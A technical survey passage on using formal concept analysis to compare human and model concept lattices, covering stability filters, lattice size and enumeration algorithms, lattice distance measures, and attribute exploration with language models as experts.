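The extent {sparrow, bat} has the intent {flies} and four subsets. Two of these subsets, {bat} and {sparrow, bat}, have the same intent, so the stability is 1/2. The sparrow alone also has feathers and lays eggs, and the empty set's intent contains all four attributes. For {sparrow, penguin}, with the intent {feathers, eggs}, only the full set has the same intent. The sparrow alone also flies and the penguin alone also swims, so the stability is 1/4.

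A filter that kept only concepts with stability above 1/4 would therefore discard "bird" and keep "flier". It would also keep the empty concept, which has a stability of 1 because the empty set's only subset is itself. Four animals are too few for stability to be useful. With five birds like the sparrow and five like the penguin, a subset of the birds has the same intent as the full set if it contains at least one bird of each type, so the stability of "bird" is (1 − 1/32)², or about 0.94.

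If one of the five penguin-like birds loses its cross for eggs, the lattice gains a concept with the intent {feathers}, which contains all ten birds. This concept exists only because of the damaged row, so every subset of the birds that yields its intent must include the damaged bird. Its stability is 0.48. The concept with the intent {feathers, eggs} contains the other nine birds and has a stability of 0.91. A concept that depends on a single row can't have a stability above 1/2, so a cutoff at 1/2 removes all such concepts. The cutoff doesn't restore the missing cross, so the tenth bird stays outside the concept of feathered egg-layers.

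This protection works only against scattered errors. If the model's direction for "lays eggs" fails on all five penguin-like birds, the spurious concept {feathers} has a stability of 0.94 and passes the filter. A model's errors are likely to cluster in this way because similar animals have similar embeddings. Adding near-copies of a row can also raise a concept's stability without adding much evidence, so a table with forty breeds of dog would make concepts about dogs look very well supported.

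Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli found in *Scalable Estimates of Concept Stability* that concepts with high stability in one sample tend to have high stability in other samples from the same population. This is useful for comparing ontologies because people want to know about birds in general, not only those in the table.

Exact stability is slow to compute. The problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest counting problems of its kind, and no known method is fast for every case. An extent of 100 objects has about 10^30 subsets. *On mining complex sequential data by means of FCA and pattern structures* (2015) reports that for a big lattice, computing stability can take much longer than building the lattice.

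There are good shortcuts. A subset fails if it lies entirely inside a narrower concept, so it is enough to know how many objects separate a concept from its nearest neighbors below. If Δ is the smallest such number and the table has |M| attributes, then:

1 − |M| · 2^(−Δ) ≤ Stab ≤ 1 − 2^(−Δ)

For the ten birds with no errors, Δ is 5 and the bounds are 0.875 and 0.969. With 100 attributes and Δ = 20, the lower bound is 0.9999. Another option is to test a sample of subsets. *Detecting Local Community Structures in Social Networks Using Concept Interestingness* (2019) spreads the samples evenly instead of drawing them at random. The error then shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of samples. Buzmakov and colleagues found that their own estimate was more accurate than ordinary random sampling.

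### Which filters recover the original concepts

Klimushkin, Obiedkov and Roth (2010), in *Approaches to the selection of relevant concepts*, tested ways to pick out the meaningful concepts in a noisy lattice and studied how to combine them. They introduced two alternatives to stability. One is the probability that an intent would be closed if all attributes were independent. The other, **separation**, measures how much of the crosses in a concept's rows and columns lie inside the concept:

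separation(A, B) = |A| · |B| / (crosses in the rows of A + crosses in the columns of B − |A| · |B|)

In the original animal table, "bird" has a separation of 4/7 and "flier" 1/2, so separation reverses their order under stability.

Kuznetsov and Makhalova ran a broader comparison on five tables, four with simple lattices and one with data on 500 mushrooms. They flipped each cell with a set probability, computed the lattice of each noisy table, and checked how well each measure ranked the original concepts above the spurious ones. They scored this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original concept ranks above a randomly chosen spurious one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

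**Robustness**, a version of stability in which the probability of keeping each object can differ from one half, gave the most consistent results. Estimates of stability based on neighboring concepts had an AUC above 0.7, but they got worse as noise increased, because noise also adds spurious neighbors. Separation and three measures from the psychology of categories did best on some tables, but their quality varied a lot, and one ranged from 0.67 to 0.95. The shape of the original lattice mattered more than the amount of noise.

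Other measures from psychology, meant to find "basic-level" concepts, did little better than guessing on noisy data. Basic-level concepts are the ones people use most readily, such as "dog" rather than "beagle" or "animal". The measures give high scores to concepts whose members resemble one another much more than the members of broader concepts do. Their failure is disappointing because basic-level concepts would be an obvious place to start a comparison with human ontologies.

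Kuznetsov and Makhalova recommend separation for noisy data, while *On mining complex sequential data* calls both separation and concept probability less reliable there. The results varied so much between tables that both could be right about their own data. A sensible approach for a model's table would be to add artificial noise to the human table, find the filter that best recovers the human concepts, and use that filter on both tables.

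A filter can only choose among the concepts in the noisy lattice, so it can't recover "bird" if errors have deleted it. The experiments also flipped cells independently, so they probably overestimate how well these filters would work on the clustered errors of a real model.

### Rules with exceptions

Noise also breaks implications. Among the ten birds, one missing cross is enough to make feathers → eggs false. An approximate implication tolerates such exceptions and reports how common they are. Its **confidence** is the share of objects with the attributes in X that also have those in Y:

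conf(X → Y) = |(X ∪ Y)′| / |X′|

With one missing cross, feathers → eggs has a confidence of 9/10. *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (Kwuida and Ignatov, 2021) traces such rules to earlier work on "almost true implications". Data miners later called them association rules and used them to find products that people buy together. A rule's confidence can be computed from two counts, but the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

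A rule can have high confidence just because its conclusion is common. In a table where 90% of the animals lay eggs, any unrelated attribute would predict eggs with a confidence of about 0.9. **Lift** is the confidence divided by the share of all objects that have the conclusion Y, so it is 1 for unrelated attributes.

Graded implications are rules that hold to a degree, so they suit attributes that are themselves matters of degree. *On minimal sets of graded attribute implications* (2014) describes such rules, which use the same kind of arrow as fuzzy concept analysis. In the table of scores, the sparrow has 0.9 for feathers and 0.8 for eggs, so with Łukasiewicz's arrow it satisfies feathers → eggs to degree 0.9. The other animals satisfy the rule fully, and the rule as a whole gets the lowest degree, 0.9. But if one animal scored 0.9 for feathers and 0 for eggs, the degree would drop to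 0.1, even if a thousand other birds satisfied the rule fully. Confidence is therefore better suited to tables with a few wrong cells.

*Exploring noisy contexts with probabilistic formal concepts* (Vityaev and Martinovich, 2017) includes probability in the definition of a concept, so that noise has less influence on which concepts form.

Among the remedies, approximate implications have the clearest record on neural networks. Examples include Hirth and Hanika's rule for orange fruit and the links Grandien and colleagues drew between SAE features.

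Unlike exact implications, these rules can't be chained. All penguins are birds and most birds fly, but no penguin flies. Similarly, if two successive links in a hierarchy of features each hold 90% of the time, the link from the bottom feature to the top one may still never hold. Anyone who reads such a hierarchy as an is-a order has to check pairs of features that aren't directly linked separately.

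## The number of concepts and the cost of computing them

Removing ten crosses from a full ten-by-ten table can increase the number of concepts from one to 1,024. Anyone comparing a model's lattice with a human one should therefore estimate the number of concepts before trying to compute them all.

### How large a lattice can get

Suppose a table has n objects and n attributes, and each object lacks exactly one attribute, different for each object. Any set A of objects then shares every attribute except the ones its members lack. An object outside A lacks one of these shared attributes, so it isn't in the closure of A. Every set of objects is therefore an extent, which means a table with 20 objects has 1,048,576 concepts. In general the table has 2^n concepts, as *On the Size of ∃-Generalized Concepts* (2017) notes.

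No table with 20 objects can have more, because an extent is a set of objects. The same argument works for attributes, so the number of concepts is at most 2 to the power of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Balchin and Spitz (2025), in *Formal Concept Analysis and Homotopical Combinatorics*, also give a bound, due to Schütt, that depends only on the number of crosses c:

number of concepts ≤ (3/2) · 2^√(c + 1) − 1

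The 20-object table has 380 crosses, so the bound is about 1.13 million concepts, slightly above the actual number. The table of four animals has nine crosses, so the bound is 12 concepts, and the table has eight.

### Why sparse tables have fewer concepts

Most real tables are sparse. An object with t attributes belongs to at most 2^t concepts, because a concept that contains an object can only have attributes of that object. For example, an encyclopedia article with two categories belongs to at most four concepts.

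A table can be sparse overall and still have a dense block with a huge number of concepts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Maximal Bicliques in Large Sparse Bipartite Graphs by Degeneracy-Anchored Enumeration*, measure this with the **degeneracy** d. It is the largest number for which some part of the table has at least d crosses in every row and every column. A table with n rows and columns in total has at most about n · 2^d concepts. Here are five of the 16 real tables they tested:

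| Table | Size | Crosses | d | Concepts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wikicat (articles and categories) | 1.85M × 183K | 3.80M | 18 | 1,677,522 | 3.2 s |
| dblp | 1.95M × 5.62M | 12.3M | 14 | 4,899,032 | 6.4 s |
| bookcrossing | 105K × 341K | 1.15M | 41 | 54,458,953 | 12.5 s |
| github | 57K × 121K | 440K | 39 | 55,346,398 | 7.7 s |
| TV | 64K × 88K | 3.23M | 115 | 19,636,996,096 | 71 min |

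These counts leave out concepts with no objects or no attributes, of which a table has at most two. The TV table has about 4,000 times as many concepts as the dblp table, though dblp has almost four times as many crosses.

Small, dense tables can have more concepts than any of these. One 109-by-109 table from group theory, whose concepts Balchin and Spitz needed to count, has 37,799,146,070 of them. Tables in that field tend to be nearly full of crosses.

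Merging objects with identical rows shrinks a table without changing the structure of its lattice, and on wikicat it removed 60% of the articles. Merging columns that differ can make the lattice larger. *On the Size of ∃-Generalized Concepts* describes tables in which the lattice grows much larger when several columns are replaced with one that means "at least one of these applies". Merging the fragments of a split SAE feature in this way could have the same effect.

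### Listing the concepts one at a time

We could find every intent by closing every subset of the attributes and discarding duplicates, but this takes exponentially many steps even if the table has only a few concepts. Sergei Kuznetsov's 1993 algorithm, Close-by-One, avoids most of this work and doesn't have to store the concepts it has already found.

The algorithm numbers the attributes, for example flies (1), swims (2), feathers (3) and eggs (4). It starts with the attributes that all objects share, then adds one attribute at a time and closes the result. After adding an attribute, it tries only higher-numbered attributes on that branch. If the closure brings in a new attribute numbered lower than the one just added, the algorithm discards the result because another branch produces the same concept.

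The four animals share no attributes, so the first intent is the empty set. The algorithm adds each attribute to it in turn:

- Adding "flies" gives {flies}, which is "flier".
- Adding "swims" gives {swims, eggs}, which is "swimmer". The closure brings in "eggs", but its number is higher than that of "swims", so the algorithm keeps the result.
- Adding "feathers" gives {feathers, eggs}, which is "bird".
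- Adding "eggs" gives {eggs}, which is "egg-layer".

Next, the algorithm extends {flies}. Adding "swims" gives all four attributes, the intent of the empty concept. Adding "feathers" gives {flies, feathers, eggs}, which is "sparrow". Adding "eggs" gives "sparrow" again, but the closure brings in "feathers", which has a lower number than "eggs", so the algorithm discards the duplicate. Adding "feathers" to {swims, eggs} then gives "penguin". The algorithm has now found all eight concepts with nine closures, one of which it discarded.

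Ganter's NextClosure, another well-known algorithm, generates closed sets in a fixed order and has the same worst-case complexity. Andrews (2015) found that the most efficient algorithms had been variants of Close-by-One. These include LCM, a data-mining program. *LCM from FCA Point of View* (2020) describes LCM as basically Close-by-One with several additions that speed it up on sparse data.

### What is hard to compute

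The time per concept grows at most polynomially with the size of the table. When Close-by-One adds objects, Ignatov gives a bound on the total time proportional to |G|² · |M| · |L|, where |G|, |M| and |L| are the numbers of objects, attributes and concepts. When it adds attributes, the bound is proportional to |M|² · |G| · |L|, so adding whichever there are fewer of gives the lower bound. For a table with 45,021 objects and 101 attributes, adding attributes makes the bound about 450 times smaller.

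The number of concepts, |L|, can be enormous, and there is no easy way to find out in advance how large it is. Counting the concepts of a table is #P-complete, a result Sakurai attributes to Kuznetsov, so it is in the same class of hard counting problems as computing stability.

Counting concepts can still be faster than listing them. For example, a formula gives the number of concepts in the 20-object table. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI-based work in 2026 disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, by producing slightly faster algorithms for them. Chen and colleagues show that these algorithms can also count concepts in less than exponential time. This has no practical use yet, because the algorithms are only faster for problems with around 2^6000 variables. Comparing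 ontologies also requires the concepts themselves, not just their number.

The canonical basis of implications is sometimes a more compact alternative. In the 20-object table, every set of attributes is closed, so only trivial rules hold and the basis is empty. But *Knowledge Cores in Large Formal Contexts* (2020) points out that the basis can also be exponentially large in the size of the table.

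Dürrschnabel, Hanika and Stubbemann (2019), in *FCA2VEC*, report the number of concepts and the number of rules in the basis for two real tables. Wiki44k, drawn from Wikidata, has 21,923 concepts and 7,040 rules. Mushroom, a table of 8,124 mushrooms and 119 attributes, has 238,710 concepts but only 2,323 rules. A third table, of 263 researchers and 8,442 publications, has just 680 concepts, but computing its basis was not feasible on their equipment. This is probably because any two publications with no author in common together imply every other publication, which can produce a huge number of rules with no real content. Faster algorithms help somewhat. Janostik, Konecny and Krajča (2020), in *LinCbO*, adapted Close-by-One to compute the basis, and their version was the most efficient in their tests.

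### How fast current programs are

The times in the table of datasets come from a new variant of Close-by-One, running on an ordinary PC. Chen and colleagues found this variant 1.6 to 35 times faster than the best earlier program. On the TV dataset, the earlier program had not finished after nine hours.

Part of the speedup on TV came from fixing a shortcut that had no effect. The shortcut, a refinement of Close-by-One, records failed attempts, such as adding "eggs" to {flies}, so the program can skip attempts that are certain to fail for the same reason. But an ordinary depth-first search explores the branches that could use this record before it has recorded the failure, and Chen and colleagues found that it skipped no attempts. When the program tried the attributes in the opposite order, it skipped 74% of the failures on TV and ran 1.3 times as fast.

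Balchin and Spitz counted the 37.8 billion concepts in their table in about 2.2 hours on a laptop, using an older parallel version of Close-by-One. Both this program and the one that processed TV found about 4.6 million concepts per second. At that rate, a table of the worst kind would take less than three days with 40 objects but almost eight years with 50.

Some real tables also have too many concepts to compute in practice. Chen and colleagues stopped a parallel run on the flickr table, which has 8.5 million crosses, after 19 days, when it had computed 1.23 × 10^14 concepts.

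These programs only count the concepts. Storing the concepts of TV at 100 bytes each would take about two terabytes. Drawing the lattice also requires finding each concept's nearest neighbors, which took Dürrschnabel and colleagues about a day for Wiki44k and Mushroom with 1,000 parallel threads. That seems like more computation than necessary, since finding the neighbors below a concept in Mushroom takes at most 119 closures, or about 28 million for all its concepts.

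### Computing only part of the lattice

An **iceberg lattice** contains only the concepts whose extents have at least a chosen number of objects. If we require at least two animals, five of the eight concepts remain: "animal", "egg-layer", "flier", "bird" and "swimmer". Adding attributes never enlarges an extent, so a program can abandon a branch once its extent is too small. Choi's *Faster Algorithms for Constructing a Concept (Galois) Lattice* describes a version of a lattice algorithm that builds only the iceberg lattice.

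The join of two concepts in the iceberg is always in the iceberg too, because its extent is at least as large as either of theirs. Their meet may be missing. For example, "sparrow" is the meet of "bird" and "flier", but it is not in the iceberg.

How much this saves depends on the cutoff. In the 20-object table, requiring at least 10 objects per concept leaves 616,666 concepts, while requiring at least 18 leaves 211. Chen and colleagues tried a similar cutoff on a dense 438-by-80 block of the flickr data, where a full count is infeasible. Counting only the concepts that include at least 50 of the 80 items on the shorter side took 14 seconds, and lowering the cutoff to 40 took 152 seconds.

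We can also compute the lattice for a random sample of the objects. Every intent in the sample's lattice is also an intent in the full one, because each intent is an intersection of rows. However, the sample can miss intents, and it can satisfy rules that are false for the full set. If we leave out the salmon, for example, two of the eight intents disappear and every remaining egg-layer has feathers.

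Sampling concepts directly is difficult because closing a random set of objects favors general concepts. Of the 16 sets of animals, six have "animal" as their closure and only one has "bird". In a large table, nearly every random set would give a concept at or near the top of the lattice.

If we care about only one concept, we can compute just its **neighborhood**. To find the concepts directly below "bird", we add each missing attribute and close the result. Adding "flies" gives "sparrow" and adding "swims" gives "penguin". To find those directly above, we add each missing object and close again. Adding the salmon gives "egg-layer" and adding the bat gives "animal", but "egg-layer" lies between "bird" and "animal", so we discard "animal". We may have to discard some results like this, but we never compute more closures than there are rows and columns combined.

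### Approximating closure with a neural network

FCA2VEC is a family of methods that place objects, attributes or sets of attributes in two or three dimensions. One of them, closure2vec, trains a network to estimate the distance between two attribute sets, defined as the number of attributes that are in only one of their closures. In the animal example, the distance is 0 between {feathers} and {feathers, eggs}, which have the same closure, and 1 between {swims} and {eggs}.

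The network has to be nonlinear because the effect of adding an attribute depends on which attributes are already in the set. Adding "eggs" to the empty set adds only "eggs" to the closure, but adding it to {flies} also adds "feathers". A linear map would make the same change both times.

Dürrschnabel and colleagues trained the network on sets of up to four attributes, each paired with a set that differed by one attribute. These sets covered about 10% of all closures. In three dimensions, concepts that were direct neighbors in the Mushroom lattice ended up 0.13 apart on average, compared with 0.49 for other pairs.

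This could help a program guess which concepts are neighbors, but the guesses would need checking. It also isn't clear that the method would scale to larger tables, since the two in this experiment had only 101 and 119 attributes. The related methods for placing single objects or attributes still require computing every concept, because they use the full list as training data.

### A large sparse autoencoder

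Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features, about ten times as many as the one Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP. We run it on a million tokens with 40 features active on each, a setting Zhang and colleagues tested. The resulting table of tokens and features has 40 million crosses, about 12 times as many as TV, but they fill only 0.06% of its cells.

If each token's features were chosen at random, the table would have roughly 110 million concepts, most of them pairs of features that happened to occur together on at least two tokens. A PC could probably list them all. But real features tend to occur in groups, which create dense blocks in the table. A block of 20 tokens and 20 features in which each token lacks a different feature would add about a million concepts. The only general upper bound from the row lengths is about 10^18 concepts, so the true number could easily be too large to list.

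A sensible first step would be to count the concepts for a few thousand tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that part of a table never has more concepts than the whole, so if the sample already has billions, there is no point in trying to count them for the full table.

A high enough cutoff would make an iceberg lattice feasible, but the lattice might keep the wrong concepts. The average feature is active on only about 610 tokens, so a cutoff of 1,000 tokens would remove most of the specific concepts, such as weekdays. The remaining features would be broad, and Zhang and colleagues found that the order among very broad features rarely reflects is-a relations.

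Computing a single closure takes little compute even at this size. To close a set of features, a program intersects their lists of tokens and then finds the features that the remaining tokens share. Such closures are enough to check whether a human concept has an exact match among the SAE's features, whether one concept lies below another, what the meet or join of two concepts is, and whether a particular rule holds. Testing all 107,519 synonym sets in Open English Wordnet would take about that many closures, provided someone had found examples of each among the tokens.

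Searching for concepts that the model has and people lack takes much more computation, because there is no list of candidates whose closures can be computed. Finding all such concepts requires the model's full lattice, and so does calculating the exact share of the model's concepts that match human ones. A search through a sample or an iceberg lattice can find some unfamiliar concepts, but it can't show that there are no others.

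## Measuring agreement between two lattices

Suppose a human table and a model's table have the same rows and columns and are small enough for us to compute both lattices. There are several ways to score how well the lattices agree, and a single wrong cell can make these scores differ widely from one another.

### One wrong cell

This model's table matches the earlier human table of four animals, except that the bat also lays eggs:

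| | flies | swims | feathers | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | × | | × | × |
| penguin | | × | × | × |
| bat | × | | | × |
| salmon | | × | | × |

The model's lattice now has seven concepts instead of eight. All seven extents also appear in the human lattice. The missing extent is {sparrow, penguin, salmon}. Every animal in the model's table lays eggs, so the model has no separate concept of an egg-laying animal.

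The rules also differ between the two tables. The rule flies → eggs holds in the model's table but fails in the human one, where the bat flies but doesn't lay eggs. The rule flies + eggs → feathers holds in the human table but fails in the model's, where the bat flies and lays eggs but has no feathers.

### Counting cells, extents and rules

The simplest measure is cell accuracy, which is 15 out of 16 here, but it can be useless for sparse tables. In *Quantifying the Conceptual Error in Dimensionality Reduction*, Hanika and Hirth (2021) compressed eleven tables into fewer columns and then reconstructed them. One table, about martial arts fights, has crosses in only 0.1% of its cells. Its reconstruction had no crosses, yet only 0.1% of the cells were wrong. The F1 score avoids this problem by ignoring cells that both tables leave empty.

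The lattice can be badly wrong even when most of the table's cells are right. Another of the tables lists 41 domesticated animals and 55 purposes people keep them for. The reconstruction got 73 of its 2,255 cells wrong, or 3.2%. The original lattice has 292 concepts. The reconstructed lattice has 148, and 68 of those have extents that don't exist in the original. For a table of chess players, 2.8% of the cells and 98% of the extents were wrong. Every extent is an intersection of columns, so an error in one column can affect all the extents that depend on it.

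Counting shared extents detects this kind of error, but it ignores what the columns mean. Suppose a model swapped flying and swimming, so that penguins and salmon fly while sparrows and bats swim. Half of its cells would be wrong, but it would have the same eight extents as the human table. If we require the intents to match as well, the model with the egg-laying bat shares only five concepts with the human lattice, out of ten distinct concepts across the two. Its most general concept and its "flier" concept have both gained the attribute "eggs".

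Counting exact matches also treats near misses as complete failures, even when an extent of 1,000 objects is wrong about only one of them. A less strict method is to close each human extent in the model's table and measure how much it grows. The human extent for egg-layers grows from three animals to four.

We can also count the rules on which the tables disagree. For each of the four attributes, there are eight sets of other attributes that might imply it, which makes 32 possible rules. The tables disagree on three of them: the two rules about the bat and the rule that every animal lays eggs.

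The two canonical bases should be compared by the rules that follow from them, not line by line. The model's basis has two rules: every animal lays eggs, and flies + swims + eggs → feathers. Neither is in the human basis, so a line-by-line comparison would find no rules in common, even though both tables satisfy feathers → eggs and swims → eggs.

### Scale-measures

Shared extents can be compared in two directions. A model might have extents that people lack, or lack extents that people have. Hanika and Hirth (2020), in *On the Lattice of Conceptual Measurements*, study this comparison using **scale-measures**. Let K and S be two tables, and let σ be a map that assigns each object of K to an object of S. The map is a scale-measure of K if, for every extent A of S, the set

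σ⁻¹(A) = {g : σ(g) ∈ A}

is an extent of K. If both tables have the same objects and σ maps each object to itself, this just means that every extent of S is also an extent of K. The map is useful when the objects differ, for example if K contains individual photographs and S contains the classes they belong to.

One of their examples is a table of seven ice cream flavors and nine ingredients, such as caramel ice and chocolate pieces. A second table describes the same flavors by six tastes. The taste table has ten extents, all of which are among the sixteen in the ingredient table, so it describes the ice creams more coarsely without conflicting with the finer description.

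All seven extents of the model with the egg-laying bat are human extents, so its table is also a scale-measure of the human one. The reverse is false because the human set of egg-layers is not an extent of the model. The **conceptual scaling error** is the set of extents that fail this test. It is empty when the model's extents are tested against the human ones, and it contains only the set of egg-layers in the other direction.

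The test only has to check the extent of each single attribute of S, because all other extents are intersections of these. Neither lattice has to be computed. For the animals, this takes four closures. A failing column also shows where the problem is, which here is the human column for eggs.

However, the model passes in one direction even though it classifies bats as egg-laying, because the test ignores column names. The test is also easy to pass if the human table has many extents. In the earlier table of 20 objects with 1,048,576 concepts, every set of objects is an extent, so any model would pass. Even in the table of four animals, half of the 16 possible sets are extents, so four columns filled in by coin tosses pass with probability 1/16.

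### Distances between lattices

*Distances Between Formal Concept Analysis Structures* (Bazin and Kahn, 2025) defines separate distances for tables, lattices and rules, each ranging from 0 to 1.

- The **factual distance** depends on the crosses that are in only one of the tables. For the egg-laying bat it is 1/10, since one of ten crosses is in only one table.
- The **conceptual distance** compares the sets of attributes that each object has, including all their subsets. One extra cross makes an object's two rows 0.5 apart, however long they are. The average over the four animals is 0.25, using a root mean square. The same calculation for columns also gives 0.25, and the definition takes the smaller of the two.
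- The **logical distance** compares, for each attribute, the sets of attributes that imply it. For the bat example it is about 0.08.

The name "conceptual distance" is a little misleading, because the calculation uses only the rows and columns, not which concepts the lattices share.

Bazin and Kahn generated 1,500 pairs of random tables with 50 objects and ten attributes, and found that the three distances were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.16. When the second table was a copy of the first with about 5% of its cells flipped, the correlations were 0.14 to 0.26. They were higher, from 0.30 to 0.60, for samples from a table of what Bob Ross included in each of his television paintings. A good score on one distance therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

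These distances all require the two tables to have the same columns. A measure that Domenach published in 2015 uses only the objects, so it could compare a human table with one whose columns are unnamed SAE features. For every pair of objects and every third object, it checks whether the third lies outside the closure of the pair. In the human table, the sparrow and the salmon share only egg-laying, so the bat lies outside their closure, but in the model's table it lies inside. The tables differ on only this one of the 12 checks. The dissimilarity is the number of differences divided by the total number of "outside" answers in both tables, which is 1/13 here.

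If the objects differ as well, somebody has to match them. *Correspondence-Based Lattice Similarity Measure* (Domenach and Rajabi, 2017) allows an object or attribute in one lattice to correspond to several in the other, or to none. Its score measures how much of each lattice's content has a counterpart in the other, minus a penalty for multiple matches. In one example with two quite different lattices and a very loose matching, replacing a mild penalty with a stronger one lowered the similarity from 48% to −31%.

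Letting a program choose the best matching, as in the Gromov–Wasserstein comparison of networks, is risky. If the model's rows for bat and penguin were swapped, the program could pair the model's bat with the human penguin and hide the swap. When people and the model can look at the same pictures or words, it is better to fix the objects in advance and match only the attributes.

### Joining two ontologies over shared examples

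FCA-Merge, a method that Stumme and Maedche introduced in 2001, combines two ontologies into one lattice instead of computing a score. As Cimiano, Hotho and colleagues describe in *Conceptual Knowledge Processing with Formal Concept Analysis and Ontologies*, a program takes a collection of documents about the ontologies' subject and finds which concepts from each ontology occur in each document. This gives one table per ontology, with the documents as rows and the concepts as columns. The program joins the tables side by side and computes a pruned version of the resulting lattice, which an engineer turns into a merged ontology.

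Suppose one ontology of tourism contains "hotel" and the other contains "accommodation". If both terms occur in exactly the same documents, they label the same point in the diagram, and the engineer might merge them. If "hotel" occurs in only some of the documents that mention accommodation, it appears lower, as a narrower concept.

We can do the same with the human table and the model's table of animals. The combined table has eight columns but still has eight concepts, since every extent in the model's lattice is also in the human lattice. In the diagram, the human and model labels for "flies" are at the same point, as are those for "swims" and "feathers". The human label "eggs" is on the concept "egg-layer", while the model's is on "animal". The diagram therefore shows which attribute the two tables disagree on, which a score of 0.25 doesn't. The model's columns could also be SAE features,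 and any feature at the same point as a human attribute would be a candidate for its counterpart.

Sharing a point is only a hint that two terms mean the same thing. "Hotel" and "check-in", for example, might share one just because they occur in the same documents. Cimiano and colleagues expect that good results will always need a person's judgment.

### Asking both sides the same questions

All these measures compare finished tables, so they can't reveal disagreements about animals missing from those tables. Attribute exploration, the question-and-answer procedure described earlier, can add new animals.

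*A General Form of Attribute Exploration* (2012) describes the classical version, in which the program never asks about a rule that already follows from the accepted ones. In Ignatov's example about means of transport, one question is whether everything that can move underwater can also move by water. The expert accepts this rule because submarines, the only underwater transport the expert knows of, can do both.

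Each question produces either a rule or a counterexample. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) points out that when no questions remain, the accepted rules are the canonical basis for the whole subject.

We can compare a model with people by asking both every question. Suppose we consider only the four animals and start with the sparrow, the penguin and the salmon, on which the tables agree. All three lay eggs, so the first question is whether every animal does. The model's answer is yes, but people reject the rule and give the bat as a counterexample. When we look up the bat in both tables, we find which cell is wrong.

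After we add the human row for the bat, three questions remain. People and the model both accept feathers → eggs and swims → eggs. They disagree about flies + eggs → feathers, which the model rejects because its table lists the bat as laying eggs. In total, four questions revealed two disagreements, both from the same cell, while comparing the tables directly would have taken 16 checks. For larger tables, this method may save nothing, since the canonical basis can be exponentially long.

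If we allow other animals, people can refute swims → eggs with the dolphin, and we can see whether the model does too. But if people and the model both accept a false rule, the procedure won't uncover the mistake. It also won't find distinctions that only the model makes, because people choose the attributes.

The classical procedure also requires an expert who can answer every question correctly, a limitation noted in *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021). Neither people nor models meet this requirement. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) uses a version in which the expert can also answer "unknown".

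Asking a language model questions in words tests what it says about animals, not necessarily how it represents them. A program could instead get answers from the model's activations. With attribute directions like Xiong's, it could look for an animal whose embedding is on the "feathers" side of one boundary but not on the "lays eggs" side of another. This tests the representation, but it can find counterexamples only among the animals on the program's list.

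Cimiano and colleagues mention OntEx, a tool that uses attribute exploration to merge two ontologies. It asks an engineer which further is-a links hold between the ontologies' concepts. This guarantees that the engineer considers every combination, but it takes so many questions that practical use requires shortcuts.

### Language models as experts

In *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, Yang and Lee (2026) used small language models as the expert. The objects were rare diseases that affect coordination, and the attributes were symptoms. Their reference table, based on curated medical annotations, has 122 diseases, 160 symptoms and 1,398 crosses. The models had no access to this table. For each question, a search program gave them relevant passages from short definitions of the diseases.

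The exploration began with 10 or 20 symptoms and added more over 20 rounds. Yang and Lee then computed F1 scores for the crosses and for the rules. They counted a model's rule as correct if it followed from the reference table, and a reference rule as recovered if it followed from the model's rules.

| Model | Crosses, 10 symptoms | Rules, 10 symptoms | Crosses, 20 symptoms | Rules, 20 symptoms |
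|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Llama scored highest on crosses both times, but Qwen scored highest on rules. Yang and Lee say scores for rules were generally lower because one missed or extra cross can affect several rules, as the bat's did.

The models were also inconsistent. In the run that started with 20 symptoms, Llama accepted 404 rules. The program logged 132 cases in which a disease in the table broke one of them, but it doesn't withdraw a rule when this happens. Someone using a model as an expert should therefore check its answers about rules against its answers about individual objects.

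In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini judged all 19,520 cells of the reference table. Its F1 score for crosses was only 0.31, but 91% of its rules were correct. Yang and Lee interpret this as a sign of caution, which seems doubtful because the reported precision and recall imply that the model marked about 3,400 crosses, more than twice as many as the reference table has. A more likely explanation is that many of the rules had no exceptions simply because no disease in the reference table has all the symptoms on the rule's left-hand side. This must be common in a table where only 7% of the cells have crosses.

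These models are small or old, so the scores don't show how well today's best models would do. The scores are also low partly because the short definitions often don't mention symptoms that the reference table includes.

*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project, asked about individual cases instead of rules. It adapted an algorithm that Angluin and others published in 1992 for learning **Horn rules**, which are implications with a single conclusion or with the conclusion "this is impossible". The algorithm needs answers to two kinds of questions. The first is whether a particular combination of attributes is possible. The second is whether the current list of rules is complete and correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a combination that shows why.

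A neural network can answer the first kind of question but not the second, which Blum and colleagues replace with a test on a random batch of combinations. If the rules and the network disagree about a combination, it becomes the counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, the rules are probably nearly right. For example, rules that are wrong about 5% of combinations would have only a 0.6% chance of passing a test of 100 random ones.

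A second difficulty is that a network may follow rules that implications can't express. Each of the four animals either flies or swims, but no implication states this. If we added an animal with an empty row, the either-or rule would fail, but every intent and implication would stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the lattices whether people and a model agree about such rules. Blum and colleagues' algorithm learns the **Horn envelope**, which is the set of all Horn rules that follow from the network's behavior. It outputs the envelope as a canonical basis, which we could compare directly with a human one.

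Let n be the number of attributes, r the number of rules in the envelope, and k the number of combinations that the network rules out but Horn rules can't. The algorithm provably needs at most (2n + 1)(r + k) tests of the whole list and (n + 1)(r + k)² questions about single combinations. For n = 20, r = 50 and k = 0, the limits are 2,050 tests and 52,500 questions. But k can be exponentially large, and then the number of questions can be too.

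Blum and colleagues tried the method on BERT-family language models, using attributes for gender, occupation, location and time period. The rules they extracted revealed gender stereotypes about occupations, in line with earlier studies.

### Concepts without a human name

A comparison may show that some of the model's concepts have no human counterpart. People need names for these concepts to discuss them, but programs for formal concept analysis usually provide only codes such as "CPizzer35".

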